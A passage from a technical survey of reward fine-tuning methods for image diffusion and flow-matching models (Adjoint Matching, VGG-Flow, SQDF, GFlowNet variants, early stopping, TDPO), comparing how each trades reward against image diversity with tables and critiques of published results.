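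For images, Uehara and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 on the aesthetic score and reported no diversity score. ELEGANT reached 8.62 with a KL weight of $\beta = 1$, and a version without the penalty reached 8.80. Their measured divergences were 0.34 and 6.03, respectively. The stated KL weight and divergence can't be on the usual scale. If a base model's scores are roughly normal with standard deviation $s$, reward weighting raises their average by $s^2/\beta$, so a rise of two points at $\beta = 1$ would need a standard deviation of 1.4 points, much larger than one would expect for pictures of animals. A divergence of 0.34 is also far too small for such a change. Perhaps the code averages the penalty over the 16,384 numbers that represent an image instead of summing it, which would make the effective $\beta$ thousands of times smaller than the stated one.

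### Forgetting the starting noise

Domingo-Enrich and colleagues keep the Gaussian starting noise and make it irrelevant. For a flow-matching model, they train with

$$\sigma_t = \sqrt{\frac{2t}{1-t}}$$

which they call the memoryless schedule. It is Flow-GRPO's schedule with $a = \sqrt{2}$ in place of 0.7, so the fresh noise is twice as strong. Near $t=1$ the schedule grows without limit, and the sampler replaces the starting noise completely before a picture begins to form. $Z(x_1,1)$ is then the same for every starting noise, and the bias factor becomes a constant.

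For older diffusion models, the memoryless schedule is the original random sampler, DDPM, so methods that train with DDPM already avoid most of the bias. Other schedules can also make the final sample independent of the starting noise. But Domingo-Enrich and colleagues prove that only the memoryless schedule lets a developer return to a deterministic sampler after tuning and still draw from the reward-weighted base distribution.

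The training method, Adjoint Matching, turns the control problem into a regression. In each iteration, the program generates images with the current model and computes the reward gradient of each finished image, $g_0 = \nabla r(x_0)/\beta$. It then carries the gradient back along the saved path, one step at a time, using only the frozen base model:

$$g_t = g_{t-h} + h\,\nabla b(x_t,t)^\top g_{t-h}$$

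The result estimates how a small change to the noisy image $x_t$ would alter the final reward. Finally, the program trains the velocity network so that its steering matches this estimate:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_t \big\|u_\theta(x_t,t) - \sigma_t\,g_t\big\|^2, \qquad u_\theta = \frac{2}{\sigma_t}\big(v_{\text{base}} - v_\theta\big)$$

Ordinary backpropagation would add terms for the fine-tuned model's own steering. Those terms average to zero at the optimum, so leaving them out reduces computation and noise without changing the solution.

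Domingo-Enrich and colleagues tuned their own flow-matching model on ImageReward and compared methods at roughly equal training time. ClipScore measures how well an image matches its prompt, and diversity is the average squared DreamSim distance times 100. All images in the table come from the deterministic sampler.

| Method | ClipScore | HPSv2 | Diversity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 28.3 | 17.9 | 56.5 |
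| ReFL | 30.1 | 23.1 | 32.7 |
| DRaFT, last step only | 31.0 | 24.4 | 27.4 |
| DRaFT, all 40 steps | 30.1 | 24.1 | 36.5 |
| Adjoint Matching, $\beta = 0.001$ | 31.4 | 23.3 | 43.1 |
| Adjoint Matching, $\beta = 0.0004$ | 31.6 | 24.1 | 39.9 |
| Adjoint Matching, $\beta = 0.00008$ | 31.7 | 24.5 | 37.2 |

At an HPSv2 score of about 24.4, Adjoint Matching kept two-thirds of the base model's diversity and one-step DRaFT kept half. Adjoint Matching's advantage over 40-step DRaFT was much smaller, with diversity scores of 39.9 and 36.5 at an HPSv2 score of 24.1 and standard errors of about 1.6 each, although Adjoint Matching followed the prompts better.

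The implementation departs from the theory in ways that could affect variety. Under the exact schedule, the last steps can change almost nothing, so Domingo-Enrich and colleagues added noise there to speed up training. They also capped the loss at each step, and about three-quarters of the terms from the earlier steps exceeded the cap and contributed no gradient. If early steps determine what kind of image appears, tuning them so lightly would preserve variety regardless of the objective. The proof also doesn't cover classifier-free guidance, a common technique that strengthens the prompt's influence, because only the prompted half of the model is tuned.

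### VGG-Flow

Adjoint Matching needs a backward pass through the base model at every step, and an iteration took 156 seconds on two A100 GPUs. VGG-Flow, from Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Gradient Guidance for Flow Matching Alignment*, avoids these passes and keeps the deterministic sampler during training. Its cost is the squared change in velocity, with a weight $\lambda$. Let $W(x,t)$ be the highest reward, minus the remaining cost, that steering can achieve from the noisy image $x$. The optimal change in velocity, in the direction of generation, is

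$$\Delta v = \frac{1}{\lambda}\nabla_x W(x,t)$$

A second, smaller network learns this gradient. It starts from the reward gradient at a one-step prediction of the finished image and learns only a correction. One loss trains its output to match the reward gradient at the finished image, and another trains its outputs at neighbouring times to be consistent with each other. The velocity network then learns to match the resulting gradient estimate.

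VGG-Flow's penalty is no longer a KL divergence, so its optimum only approximates the reward-weighted base distribution. Liu and colleagues prove that the penalty limits how far the tuned model's images move from the base model's, so merging very different images should incur a large penalty. But the KL divergence also contains a term for how strongly the new velocity squeezes nearby images together. VGG-Flow omits this term because it takes a lot of compute, which leaves small-scale variety less protected.

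Liu and colleagues tuned Stable Diffusion 3 for 400 updates on each of three rewards. They computed FID against the base model's images for each prompt.

| Reward model | Method | Reward | DreamSim diversity | FID |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic | Base model | 5.99 | 0.231 | 212 |
| | ReFL | 10.00 | 0.056 | 1338 |
| | DRaFT | 9.54 | 0.078 | 1518 |
| | Adjoint Matching | 6.87 | 0.223 | 465 |
| | VGG-Flow | 8.24 | 0.221 | 375 |
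| HPSv2 | Base model | 0.280 | 0.224 | 558 |
| | ReFL | 0.387 | 0.141 | 1195 |
| | DRaFT | 0.376 | 0.151 | 1177 |
| | Adjoint Matching | 0.359 | 0.141 | 1246 |
| | VGG-Flow | 0.386 | 0.184 | 1161 |
| PickScore | Base model | 21.81 | 0.278 | 589 |
| | ReFL | 23.19 | 0.177 | 997 |
| | DRaFT | 23.00 | 0.190 | 968 |
| | Adjoint Matching | 22.78 | 0.197 | 1033 |
| | VGG-Flow | 23.21 | 0.209 | 1058 |

The HPSv2 results give the clearest comparison of diversity, because VGG-Flow and ReFL reached almost the same reward. VGG-Flow kept 82% of the base model's diversity and ReFL kept 63%. Their rewards also match on PickScore, but the diversity gap is smaller and VGG-Flow has the worse FID. The FID figures are weak evidence, since even the base model's FID against itself is in the hundreds.

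On HPSv2, Adjoint Matching had a lower reward and less variety than VGG-Flow, even though its theoretical target is more exact. Liu and colleagues ran Adjoint Matching themselves and discarded samples whose gradients were too large, so a better-tuned run might do better.

### The soft Q-function method

SQDF, the method from Kang and colleagues that came up earlier in connection with replay buffers, estimates the steering without a value network or a backward pass through many steps. The soft Q-function is the value of choosing a particular next noisy image, and here it equals $\beta\log Z(x_{t-1},t-1)$. Kang and colleagues replace it with the reward of a single prediction of the finished image:

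$$Q(x_t,x_{t-1}) \approx \gamma^{t-1}\,r\big(\hat x_0(x_{t-1})\big)$$

The program takes a stored noisy image, denoises it by one step, jumps to a predicted final image and backpropagates the reward through the denoising step. A consistency model, a network trained to make such jumps, predicts the final image. The ordinary one-step estimate is poor at high noise because it averages over many possible images. Without the consistency model, the aesthetic score after training was 7.10 instead of 7.87.

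The discount factor $\gamma$, set to 0.9 for the aesthetic reward, reduces the influence of early steps, where the predictions are least reliable. With 50 steps, the reward at the first and noisiest step has a weight of $0.9^{49} \approx 0.006$, while the KL penalty keeps its full weight. Relative to the reward, the KL penalty is therefore about 175 times as strong at the first step as at the last, which is close to the strong-then-weak penalty that Jena and colleagues recommend. When Kang and colleagues removed the discount, the final aesthetic score was higher, but prompt alignment and diversity dropped sharply.

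Another experiment on Stable Diffusion 1.5 compared SQDF with versions of DDPO and DRaFT that had an added KL penalty, varying the penalty weight for all three methods. SQDF kept more diversity and better prompt alignment at most reward levels. All three objectives combine the same reward with a KL penalty, so the form of the penalty alone can't explain the result. The discount probably accounts for part of it. The samplers also differed, with SQDF using DDPM and DRaFT using DDIM, which leaves the starting-noise bias in place.

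### What exactness buys

An exact method gives $\beta$ a definite meaning, but a small $\beta$ can still remove most of the variety. In the cat example at $\beta = 0.02$, the exact target has 1.06 effective kinds, while the biased optimum has 2.06 because it can't move the photograph noises. Removing the bias can therefore reduce variety at a fixed $\beta$, even though it gives a better trade-off at a fixed reward.

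The image experiments also seem to have stopped far from their optima. At a KL weight as small as 0.00008, the exact target would have almost no variety, yet Adjoint Matching kept two-thirds of the base model's diversity. In VGG-Flow's ablation, a tenfold change in the cost weight affected how fast the reward rose but did not significantly change diversity at a given reward. The weight seems to have mainly controlled training speed in these runs.

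To benefit from the guarantee, a developer would need to choose a $\beta$ large enough that the target distribution is itself diverse, and train until both reward and diversity stop changing.

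## GFlowNet fine-tuning

Generative flow networks, or GFlowNets, are another way to reach the reward-weighted base distribution. A GFlowNet builds an object step by step and is trained to produce each finished object with probability proportional to its reward. Emmanuel Bengio and colleagues introduced the idea in 2021, and drug discovery became one of its uses because chemists usually want many good candidate molecules, not just the best one.

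### Probability as a flow

A GFlowNet treats denoising as a flow, like water through a network of pipes, that starts at pure noise, passes through progressively less noisy images, and ends at finished ones. If the flow reaching each finished image equals its reward, choosing each denoising step in proportion to the flow generates each image with probability proportional to its reward.

The forward policy $P_F(s' \mid s)$ is the probability of moving from state $s$ to the next state $s'$. In a diffusion model it is the denoising step $p_\theta(x_{t-1} \mid x_t)$. The backward policy $P_B(s \mid s')$ is the share of the water at $s'$ that came from $s$. Here it is the fixed noising process $q(x_t \mid x_{t-1})$, which adds a little noise to an image. (Papers on diffusion models usually use "forward" for noising, the opposite of its meaning here.) The flow function $F(s)$ is the total amount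 of water passing through $s$, and at a finished image it equals the reward $R$. The three fit together if every pipe satisfies the detailed balance condition:

$$F(s)\,P_F(s' \mid s) = F(s')\,P_B(s \mid s')$$

Both sides of the equation give the amount of water in the pipe from $s$ to $s'$. The left side calculates it from the upstream end, $s$, and the right side from the downstream end, $s'$.

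Suppose there are two possible images, A with a reward of 3 and B with a reward of 1, and two half-finished images, $u$ and $v$. Adding noise to A gives $u$ two-thirds of the time and $v$ one-third of the time, while adding noise to B always gives $v$. The flow through $u$ is then $3 \times 2/3 = 2$, and the flow through $v$ is $3 \times 1/3 + 1 = 2$. Detailed balance then requires the forward policy to go to $u$ and $v$ equally often, always continue from $u$ to A, and choose evenly between A and B from $v$. The model therefore produces A with probability $1/2 + 1/4 = 3/4$, which is A's share of the total reward.

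The backward policy matters because A has two routes and B has only one. If every route had a probability proportional to the reward at its end, A would get 6/7 instead of 3/4. In a diffusion model each image has infinitely many routes, and *Improving GFlowNets for Text-to-Image Diffusion Alignment* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) points out that weighting them this way doesn't give a finite total. The backward policy avoids this by dividing each image's reward among its routes.

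A diffusion model's noising process must also erase the image almost completely. The sampler always draws its starting noise from the same Gaussian, so the flow at the start must have the same shape as that Gaussian. The memoryless schedule in Adjoint Matching enforces this condition.

### Proportional sampling and maximization

The table below shows how often a model fine-tuned with different training goals would produce images A and B, if the base model produced A 10% of the time and B 90% of the time.

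| Goal | A (reward 3) | B (reward 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10% | 90% |
| Maximize the average reward | 100% | 0% |
| Sample in proportion to $R$ | 75% | 25% |
| Sample in proportion to $R^2$ | 90% | 10% |
| Sample in proportion to $R^{10}$ | 99.998% | 0.002% |
| Sample in proportion to $R$ × base model | 25% | 75% |
| Sample in proportion to $R^{10}$ × base model | 99.98% | 0.02% |

*Discovering Latent Graphs with GFlowNets for Diverse Conditional Image Generation* (2025) contrasts sampling in proportion to reward, which preserves every rewarded mode, with reinforcement learning, which seeks the maximum. This contrast holds for the third row of the table but is hardly visible in the fifth. Papers on fine-tuning image models almost always raise the reward to a power $\kappa$ (the reward exponent), and a large $\kappa$ makes proportional sampling nearly the same as maximization.

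### DAG

Zhang and colleagues, at Apple, applied detailed balance to Stable Diffusion in a method called DAG (diffusion alignment with GFlowNets). It trains two networks, the generator and a smaller network $F_\phi$ that estimates the flow through any noisy image. The program generates images with the current generator, scores them, and penalizes each denoising step by how far its two sides are from balance:

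$$\ell_{\text{DB}} = \big(\log F_\phi(x_t) + \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t) - \log F_\phi(x_{t-1}) - \log q(x_t\mid x_{t-1})\big)^2$$

DAG uses the reward only at the last step, where it sets $F_\phi(x_0)$ to the reward. It doesn't need the reward's gradient, so it works with black-box rewards such as image file size.

With 50 denoising steps, information about the reward would take a long time to reach the early steps. Zhang and colleagues therefore write the flow as $F_\phi(x_t) = \tilde F_\phi(x_t)\,R(\hat x_0)$, where $\hat x_0$ is the one-step estimate of the finished image, so the network only has to learn a correction to the predicted reward. On the aesthetic score, training made little progress without the factor $R(\hat x_0)$ or when they scored the noisy image $x_t$ instead of the estimate.

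A second version, DAG-KL, trains the generator with REINFORCE, using $-b$ as the reward for each step, where $b$ is the expression inside the square above. This raises the probability of steps that are rarer than balance requires. Zhang and colleagues prove that the two versions have the same expected gradient for the generator, up to a constant factor, if the training samples come from the current model. They differ when the program makes several updates on one batch, where DAG-KL adds clipping in the style of Flow-GRPO.

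DAG trains the model to sample in proportion to $R^\kappa$ over all possible images, and this target doesn't include the base model's distribution. A model that matched the target exactly would be a poor image generator, because there are far more possible images of static than natural pictures. Zhang and colleagues define $R$ as the exponential of the score and set $\kappa = 100$, so a natural picture that scores two aesthetic points higher than static would be $e^{200}$ times as likely as one particular image of static. But Stable Diffusion represents an image with 16,384 numbers. If static could take a range of values just 2% wider in each of them, it would occupy about $e^{324}$ times as much space as natural pictures, and almost every sample would be static. DAG's images still look natural, probably because training starts at the base model, changes only a LoRA and stops early. Zhang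 and colleagues suggest multiplying the target by the base model's distribution, which only requires replacing $q$ in the loss with the base model's denoising step.

DAG was compared with DDPO on Stable Diffusion 1.5. The table gives reward first and diversity second. The DDPO results come from its last checkpoint, and the DAG results come from the earliest saved checkpoint with a higher reward than DDPO's.

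| Reward model | DDPO | DAG-DB | DAG-KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aesthetic | 6.33 / 13.59 | 6.63 / 14.09 | 6.50 / 13.63 |
| ImageReward | 0.29 / 26.04 | 0.51 / 44.91 | 0.48 / 30.37 |
| HPSv2 | 0.29 / 19.49 | 0.30 / 17.95 | 0.30 / 21.85 |
| Small file size | -44.74 / 27.32 | -37.23 / 38.94 | -34.67 / 41.30 |
| Large file size | 197.83 / 25.72 | 294.68 / 35.25 | 218.93 / 27.68 |

DAG learned faster on every reward. In a longer comparison on the aesthetic score, both versions of DAG reached 7.66, against 6.32 for DDPO and 6.19 for DPOK. DAG's advantage in diversity is less certain, because the differences are tiny on the aesthetic score and DAG-DB is less diverse than DDPO on HPSv2.

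Zhang and colleagues also used an odd measure of diversity, the FID between two batches of 2,048 images from the same model. With unlimited images, this FID would be zero for any model, so the figures consist entirely of sampling error. That error grows with the spread of the images, but the spread includes differences between prompts. A model that always drew the same wolf and the same hen would still score as somewhat diverse because the wolf and the hen differ.

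A small experiment on CIFAR-10, a set of tiny images in ten classes, is more convincing on variety. The reward was the probability, according to a classifier, that an image showed a car, truck, ship or plane. DDPO and DAG both reached almost the maximum reward, but DDPO produced only one kind of plane, while DAG produced a range of vehicles. A great many images tie for the top score on this task, so DDPO could have kept much more variety without losing reward. However, the evidence is only sample images from one toy task.

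### Differentiating the balance condition

DAG ignores the reward's gradient even when it is available. Liu, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Diversity-Preserving Diffusion Alignment via Gradient-Informed GFlowNets*, put it to use in ∇-GFlowNet (the team later designed VGG-Flow). They take the logarithm of the detailed balance condition and differentiate it with respect to the cleaner image $x_{t-1}$. The term $\log F(x_t)$ doesn't depend on $x_{t-1}$, so it disappears:

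$$\nabla \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t) = \nabla \log q(x_t\mid x_{t-1}) + \nabla \log F(x_{t-1})$$

A model that met this condition would sample in proportion to $R^\kappa$ alone, like DAG. To bring in the base model, Liu and colleagues use the fact that a well-trained base model satisfies a balance condition of its own, with the same noising process and its own flow $F_0$. Subtracting one condition from the other cancels $q$ and leaves the residual form:

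$$\nabla \log p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t) - \nabla \log p_0(x_{t-1}\mid x_t) = \nabla \log \tilde F(x_{t-1}), \qquad \tilde F = \frac{F}{F_0}$$

Both denoising steps are Gaussians with variance $s_t^2$, so the left side is the difference between their means divided by $s_t^2$. The tuned model should therefore denoise like the base model, but with the mean shifted in the direction that increases $\tilde F$. The optimal-control methods give the same rule. At the optimum, $\tilde F(x_t)$ is the average of $R^\kappa$ over the images the base model could make from $x_t$. This average is the function $Z$ from the steering formula.

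For a given $x_t$, the right side varies slightly with the $x_{t-1}$ that the sampler draws, but the left side does not. Training can therefore match the two sides only on average. This mismatch matters less when the steps are small.

To pass information from clean images back to noisy ones, a second condition is also needed. Differentiating with respect to $x_t$ instead gives this condition, which ties the same denoising step to $\nabla \log \tilde F(x_t)$. Liu and colleagues add the squared errors of the two conditions, weighted by $w_F$ and $w_B$. They prove that if both errors are zero everywhere and $\tilde F$ has the right gradient at finished images, the model samples in proportion to $R^\kappa$ times the base distribution.

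### Predicting the reward in one step

A second network could learn $\nabla \log \tilde F$ from scratch, but only slowly. Liu and colleagues start it from the same kind of prediction that DAG uses, now in gradient form:

$$\nabla \log \tilde F(x_t) = \kappa\,\alpha_t^2\,\nabla_{x_t} \log R\big(\hat x_0(x_t)\big) + g_\phi(x_t)$$

The first term is the gradient of the predicted reward, and the network $g_\phi$ learns to correct the error in this term. Training pulls $g_\phi$ towards zero at finished images, where no prediction is needed. The factor $\alpha_t^2$, the squared strength of the image in the noisy mixture, rises from close to 0 at the start of denoising, where predictions are poor, to 1 at the end. Without this factor, the reward rose faster, but the images were less diverse and moved further from the base model's. SQDF's discount factor has much the same effect.

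It is doubtful that $g_\phi$ contributes much. Setting $w_B = 0$ removes the condition that connects $\tilde F$ across successive steps, but this barely changed the results on the aesthetic score (a reward of 7.86 and diversity of 29.21, against 7.90 and 29.67). *Reward Score Matching* goes further, reducing the method to the gradient of the predicted reward and treating the rest as redundant. It also notes that this gradient has a large bias at noisy steps. If $g_\phi$ doesn't correct the bias, the method in practice steers the early steps more weakly and less accurately than the theory prescribes. Weak steering at those steps would help preserve diversity for a reason unrelated to balance.

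### The target is the KL-penalized optimum

The reward models used here give scores that can be negative, so GFlowNet methods define $R = e^{r}$, where $r$ is the score. The residual target is then

$$p_0(x)\,R(x)^\kappa = p_0(x)\,e^{\kappa r(x)}$$

up to normalization. With $\beta = 1/\kappa$, this is exactly the reward-weighted base distribution, the optimum of KL-penalized reward tuning. An exponent of 50 corresponds to a KL weight of 0.02, which in the cat example leaves 99% paintings. A residual GFlowNet trained to perfection would be exactly as varied, or as collapsed, as a perfectly trained model with the matching KL penalty.

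Any advantage over a KL penalty must therefore come from how the models are trained. The methods differ in how they estimate the gradient, which samples they learn from, how they weight the denoising steps and how far from the optimum they stop. The plain form of DAG is an exception because it has a different target, which corresponds to maximizing the reward plus an entropy bonus, with no pull towards the base model.

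### The Aesthetic Score results

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned Stable Diffusion 1.5 for up to 200 updates with each method, using three random seeds and rank-8 LoRA. The aesthetic runs used the 45 animal prompts. Diversity is the DreamSim measure times 100, computed on batches of 64 images. FID compares each model's images with the base model's, prompt by prompt. Each row shows the checkpoint with the highest average reward. "Residual DB" is DAG with the base model in its target.

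| Method | Aesthetic reward | Diversity | FID | HPSv2 reward | Diversity (HPSv2 runs) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.83 | 35.91 | 216 | 0.238 | 37.75 |
| DDPO | 6.68 | 32.96 | 312 | 0.252 | 3.49 (see below) |
| ReFL | 9.53 | 8.20 | 1765 | 0.367 | 19.84 |
| DRaFT-1 | 10.16 | 4.24 | 1665 | 0.370 | 18.96 |
| DAG-DB | 7.73 | 15.88 | 595 | 0.252 | 32.50 |
| Residual DB | 7.20 | 19.38 | 1065 | 0.255 | 32.49 |
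| ∇-GFlowNet | 7.90 | 29.67 | 317 | 0.353 | 24.39 |

On the aesthetic score, ∇-GFlowNet kept 83% of the base model's diversity and DRaFT-1, which backpropagates through only the last step, kept 12%. But the rewards are not matched. DRaFT-1 scored more than two points higher, and an earlier checkpoint of the same run would have been more varied. Liu and colleagues also plotted reward against diversity for checkpoints saved every five updates, and there ReFL and DRaFT generally did worse than ∇-GFlowNet. That is better support than the table, though it comes from the team that designed the method. (A 2026 retest of ∇-GFlowNet comes up later.)

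The comparison with DAG-DB is fairer because the aesthetic rewards are similar, at 7.90 for ∇-GFlowNet and 7.73 for DAG-DB. Their diversity scores are 29.67 and 15.88. Including the base model in the target, as ∇-GFlowNet does and DAG-DB doesn't, doesn't seem to explain this gap, since Residual DB also includes it and still ended with a lower reward and much less diversity than ∇-GFlowNet. Two methods built for the same form of target can therefore preserve very different amounts of diversity after 200 updates.

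The reward gradient is the obvious explanation for the gap, because it gives cleaner updates and therefore less aimless drift, but the settings also differed in other ways. To stabilize training, every GFlowNet run penalized the change in the generator's predictions from one update to the next, with a weight of 2,000 for ∇-GFlowNet and 1 for the other two. The losses have different scales, so the weights aren't directly comparable, but the penalty may account for part of the gap. Residual DB was also very unstable, and its FID had a standard deviation of 587 across seeds.

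On HPSv2, ∇-GFlowNet kept 65% of the base model's diversity and ReFL kept 53%, a much smaller gap than on the aesthetic score. ReFL's reward was slightly higher.

Two parts of the published table look misprinted. DDPO's diversity on HPSv2 is listed as 3.49, which would mean an almost total collapse, yet its images had the lowest FID of any tuned model and its reward had hardly moved. The intended figure may be 34.9. The ImageReward column also seems to mix two scales. Its stated unit is tenths, which gives rewards of 0.470 for DAG-DB and 0.647 for residual DB, but only 0.159 for DRaFT-1, which maximizes the reward directly. The DAG-DB figure is plausible, since Zhang and colleagues had measured 0.51 for a DAG-DB checkpoint. But DDPO's reward would be 0.027, compared with 0.29 in their experiments, so the entries for DDPO, ReFL and DRaFT are probably in whole units. Until someone confirms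 the scale, the column can't be used to compare the methods.

### Changing the reward exponent

Liu and colleagues tried exponents of 5,000, 7,000 and 10,000 on the aesthetic score. A higher exponent made the reward rise faster, but it also made the images less diverse and moved them further from the base model's. The theory predicts changes in this direction, but faster learning alone could explain them, as a similar test in the VGG-Flow paper suggests.

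These exponents are so large that the exact target would be almost a single image per prompt. An exponent of 5,000 is equivalent to a KL weight of 0.0002. At the optimum, an image that scores 0.01 aesthetic points higher than another becomes $e^{50}$, or about $5 \times 10^{21}$, times as likely relative to it as under the base model. For HPSv2, Liu and colleagues used an exponent of 500,000. A model that keeps 83% of its diversity must be far from the exact target. They chose the range so that the reward's gradient would outweigh the base model's own. The exponent seems to mainly control how fast the model changes, while the penalty on sudden changes slows it down.

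In another test, they weakened the base model's influence instead, replacing $p_0$ in the target with $p_0^\eta$ for $\eta$ below 1. The model learned faster and reached a better trade-off between reward and diversity. The trade-off may have improved because a power below 1 flattens the base model's distribution, which is the source of the variety. With $\eta = 0.5$, the cat model's shares of 50%, 30% and 20% would become about 42%, 32% and 26% before any reward weighting. This explanation is tentative because the training program only approximates the power by scaling the base model's gradient.

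### Relative trajectory balance

Venkatraman, Jain and colleagues (2024), in *Amortizing intractable inference in diffusion models for vision, language, and control*, balance whole denoising paths instead of single steps. Multiplying the residual balance conditions along a path cancels all the flows in between and leaves one number $Z$ for each prompt. The loss is the squared error of what remains:

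$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RTB}} = \Big(\log Z + \sum_{t=1}^{T}\log\frac{p_\theta(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)}{p_0(x_{t-1}\mid x_t)} - \kappa \log R(x_0)\Big)^2$$

Training requires no flow network, and the reward can be a black box. Training can also avoid learning $Z$ by minimizing the variance of the remaining terms across a batch. But the loss for one image involves all its denoising steps, which takes a lot of memory. Venkatraman and colleagues reduce memory use by backpropagating through only some of the steps.

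Relative trajectory balance differs less from DPOK than its presentation as an unbiased alternative suggests. DPOK's penalty is only an upper bound on the KL divergence between finished images, but the bound becomes exact at the optimum if the starting noise has almost no influence on the image. With a fixed starting distribution, relative trajectory balance needs the same condition to be unbiased, because a single $Z$ must fit every starting noise. The gradients are also closely related. When the paths come from the current model, the expected gradient of $\mathcal{L}_{\text{RTB}}$ is that of the KL-penalized reward, up to a constant factor. Unlike DPOK's gradient, it includes the effect of early steps on later ones.

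On CIFAR-10, with a classifier as the reward, relative trajectory balance had a diversity of 0.244 and DPOK 0.242, a difference well within the variation between classes. DDPO without a penalty had 0.158. On Stable Diffusion 1.5 with ImageReward, relative trajectory balance matched or beat DPOK on reward, and both produced more varied images than DDPO on average. Relative trajectory balance and reinforcement learning with a KL penalty differed more clearly on a toy problem, where the base model produced 25 clusters of points and the reward allowed only nine. Relative trajectory balance came close to the correct distribution, whereas reinforcement learning reproduced it inaccurately even with a tuned KL penalty.

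### Missing modes and a loss of zero

A balance loss guarantees the right distribution only if it is zero everywhere, but training measures it only on the samples it uses. In the cat example with $\kappa = 10$, the target has 18% photographs, 29% drawings and 53% paintings. A model could collapse to producing only paintings while keeping their relative probabilities from the base model. Each painting would then be five times as likely as before, and all of them have the same reward, so $Z = 0.2\,e^{10}$ would make the relative trajectory balance loss zero for every image the model produces, even though almost half of the target is missing. KL penalties have the same problem with images the model no longer generates.

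*Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets* (2026) examines when a small balance loss implies accurate sampling. It notes that the balance relations alone don't settle this, and cites a guarantee from the same year that requires a uniform bound on the error, not merely a small average. Dall'Antonia, da Silva and colleagues (2025), in *Boosted GFlowNets*, found that routes to easily reached regions dominate training, while modes that are hard to reach receive almost no gradient. They therefore trained several GFlowNets in sequence, each on the part of the reward that the earlier ones had not covered. This improved coverage on synthetic problems and in peptide design, but for an image generator it would mean training and storing several models.

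GFlowNet losses do allow a simpler remedy, because they remain valid for samples from any source. Venkatraman and colleagues suggest taking images known to be good, adding noise to them step by step, and training on the resulting paths in reverse. For reward tuning, the base model could supply these images. Half of its cat images are photographs, so the loss would immediately penalize the tuned model if it had stopped making photographs. The image experiments make little use of this option. DAG trains on the current model's samples, as did Venkatraman and colleagues in their CIFAR-10 comparison, and ∇-GFlowNet trains on samples from one round earlier.

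## Early stopping, LoRA rank and LoRA scaling

Many of the tuned models described so far probably kept some variety because training ended long before the optimum. Early stopping does this deliberately: the developer saves checkpoints during training and uses one from before the images deteriorate. LoRA scaling reduces the change in the weights after training has finished. A low LoRA rank restricts the kinds of change training can make. All three methods limit how far, or in which directions, the weights move from the base model's, without changing the reward or the objective.

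### When to stop

The signal for when to stop has to come from something that training doesn't optimize, because the training reward normally keeps rising while the images lose variety. Stopping at a fixed reward, such as an aesthetic score of 7.8, doesn't guarantee variety either, since SQDF and SEIKO both ended near that score with very different amounts of it.

One candidate is a held-out reward, a reward model not used in training. If it falls while the training reward rises, the generator is probably exploiting a flaw in the training reward. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) give an early example in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, which introduced DDPO. They tuned one model on DPOK's four prompts, with ImageReward as the training reward and the LAION aesthetic score as the held-out reward. They report significant overoptimization only for "four wolves in the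 park", where the aesthetic score began to drop within 25,000 scored images. Averaging over prompts could hide such a drop, and stopping early enough to avoid it might mean lower reward on the other prompts.

A held-out reward is a poor measure of diversity because it scores one image at a time. When Liu and colleagues trained with Flow-GRPO on PickScore without a KL penalty, different seeds produced nearly identical images while ImageReward and the aesthetic score rose, so a developer watching those two scores would have had no reason to stop training.

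The developer has to measure diversity to protect it. GRPO already generates a group of images for each prompt, so a training program could track the average distance between them, as He and colleagues do when they evaluate their models. This would add little computation beyond running an image encoder. Diversity usually falls from the start, however, so its curve has no turning point either, and the developer has to choose a minimum at which to stop. With a minimum of 80% of the base model's diversity, the plain GRPO run on GenEval in the GARDO experiments would have stopped well before its end. The developer would also need a held-out quality score, because broken images increase the measured distances.

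The DDPO team relied on human inspection. Black and colleagues chose not to study overoptimization in their main experiments. For each method, they picked by hand the last checkpoint before the model began to deteriorate, and took their sample images from it. They justified this by citing work on language models by Leo Gao and colleagues, which suggests that a KL penalty may be no better in practice than stopping early. (Liu and colleagues later disputed this on the basis of their Flow-GRPO runs.)

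Black and colleagues describe failures that were easy to see. A model rewarded for images that compress badly ended up producing noise. Another, rewarded when a vision-language model recognized the right number of animals, wrote "sixx ttutttas" above a picture of eight turtles. Diversity collapse is harder to spot because it shows only when someone compares images from several seeds for the same prompt.

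### Losses that come early

Early stopping works only if the model gains most of the reward before it loses most of its diversity. *Avoiding mode collapse in diffusion models fine-tuned with reinforcement learning* (2024) gives a reason to doubt that this happens. The paper compares faces from a base model with faces from the same model after DDPO tuning. The average aesthetic score had risen only from 5.11 to 5.58, but the tuned model's images already clustered tightly around the base model's highest-scoring image. This is weak evidence because it is a single plot without a diversity score. But if diversity often disappears this quickly, the useful checkpoints are very close to the start of training.

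Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Confronting Reward Overoptimization for Diffusion Models*, look for the cause of overoptimization in primacy bias, the tendency of reinforcement learning to overfit to early experience. (They are not the team behind DAG.) Their algorithm, TDPO, adds a critic to DDPO. The critic is a small network $R_\phi$ that predicts the final reward from a noisy image $x_t$. When the program updates denoising step $t$, it replaces the reward with the difference

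$$r(x_0) - R_\phi(x_t)$$

TDPO also updates the generator separately for each denoising step, which gives 100 updates per round of sampling where the original DDPO makes two.

To study primacy bias, Zhang and colleagues divided the critic's neurons into dormant ones, whose output is always zero, and active ones. They trained on the aesthetic score, reset one group of neurons at regular intervals, and used ImageReward as the held-out reward. Resetting the active neurons reduced overoptimization. Resetting all the neurons made it worse, and resetting only the dormant ones made it worse still. They conclude that primacy bias is in the active neurons, while the dormant ones protect against overoptimization. The final version, TDPO-R, resets the active neurons every ten rounds and scored better on the held-out reward than a version with a KL penalty.

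The explanation is less certain than the result. A dormant neuron adds nothing to the critic's output, so any protection it gives must be indirect. Resetting dormant neurons brought some of them back into use, while resetting active neurons left many more dormant. The results would therefore also fit a simpler explanation, that a critic with less capacity leads to less overfitting.

In TDPO as written, the critic's prediction also serves as the baseline $b$ in REINFORCE. Subtracting a baseline makes the updates less noisy but doesn't change their average, so TDPO has the same objective as DDPO and the same collapsed optimum. Any benefit must come from the path that training takes, which does seem to matter. When Zhang and colleagues ran DDPO with 100 updates per round, it learned faster but did worse on held-out rewards at a given training reward.

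Resetting a critic can't help GRPO or DRaFT, which don't have one. Zhang and colleagues also tried resetting active neurons in the generator's LoRA, but this erased most of what the model had learned.

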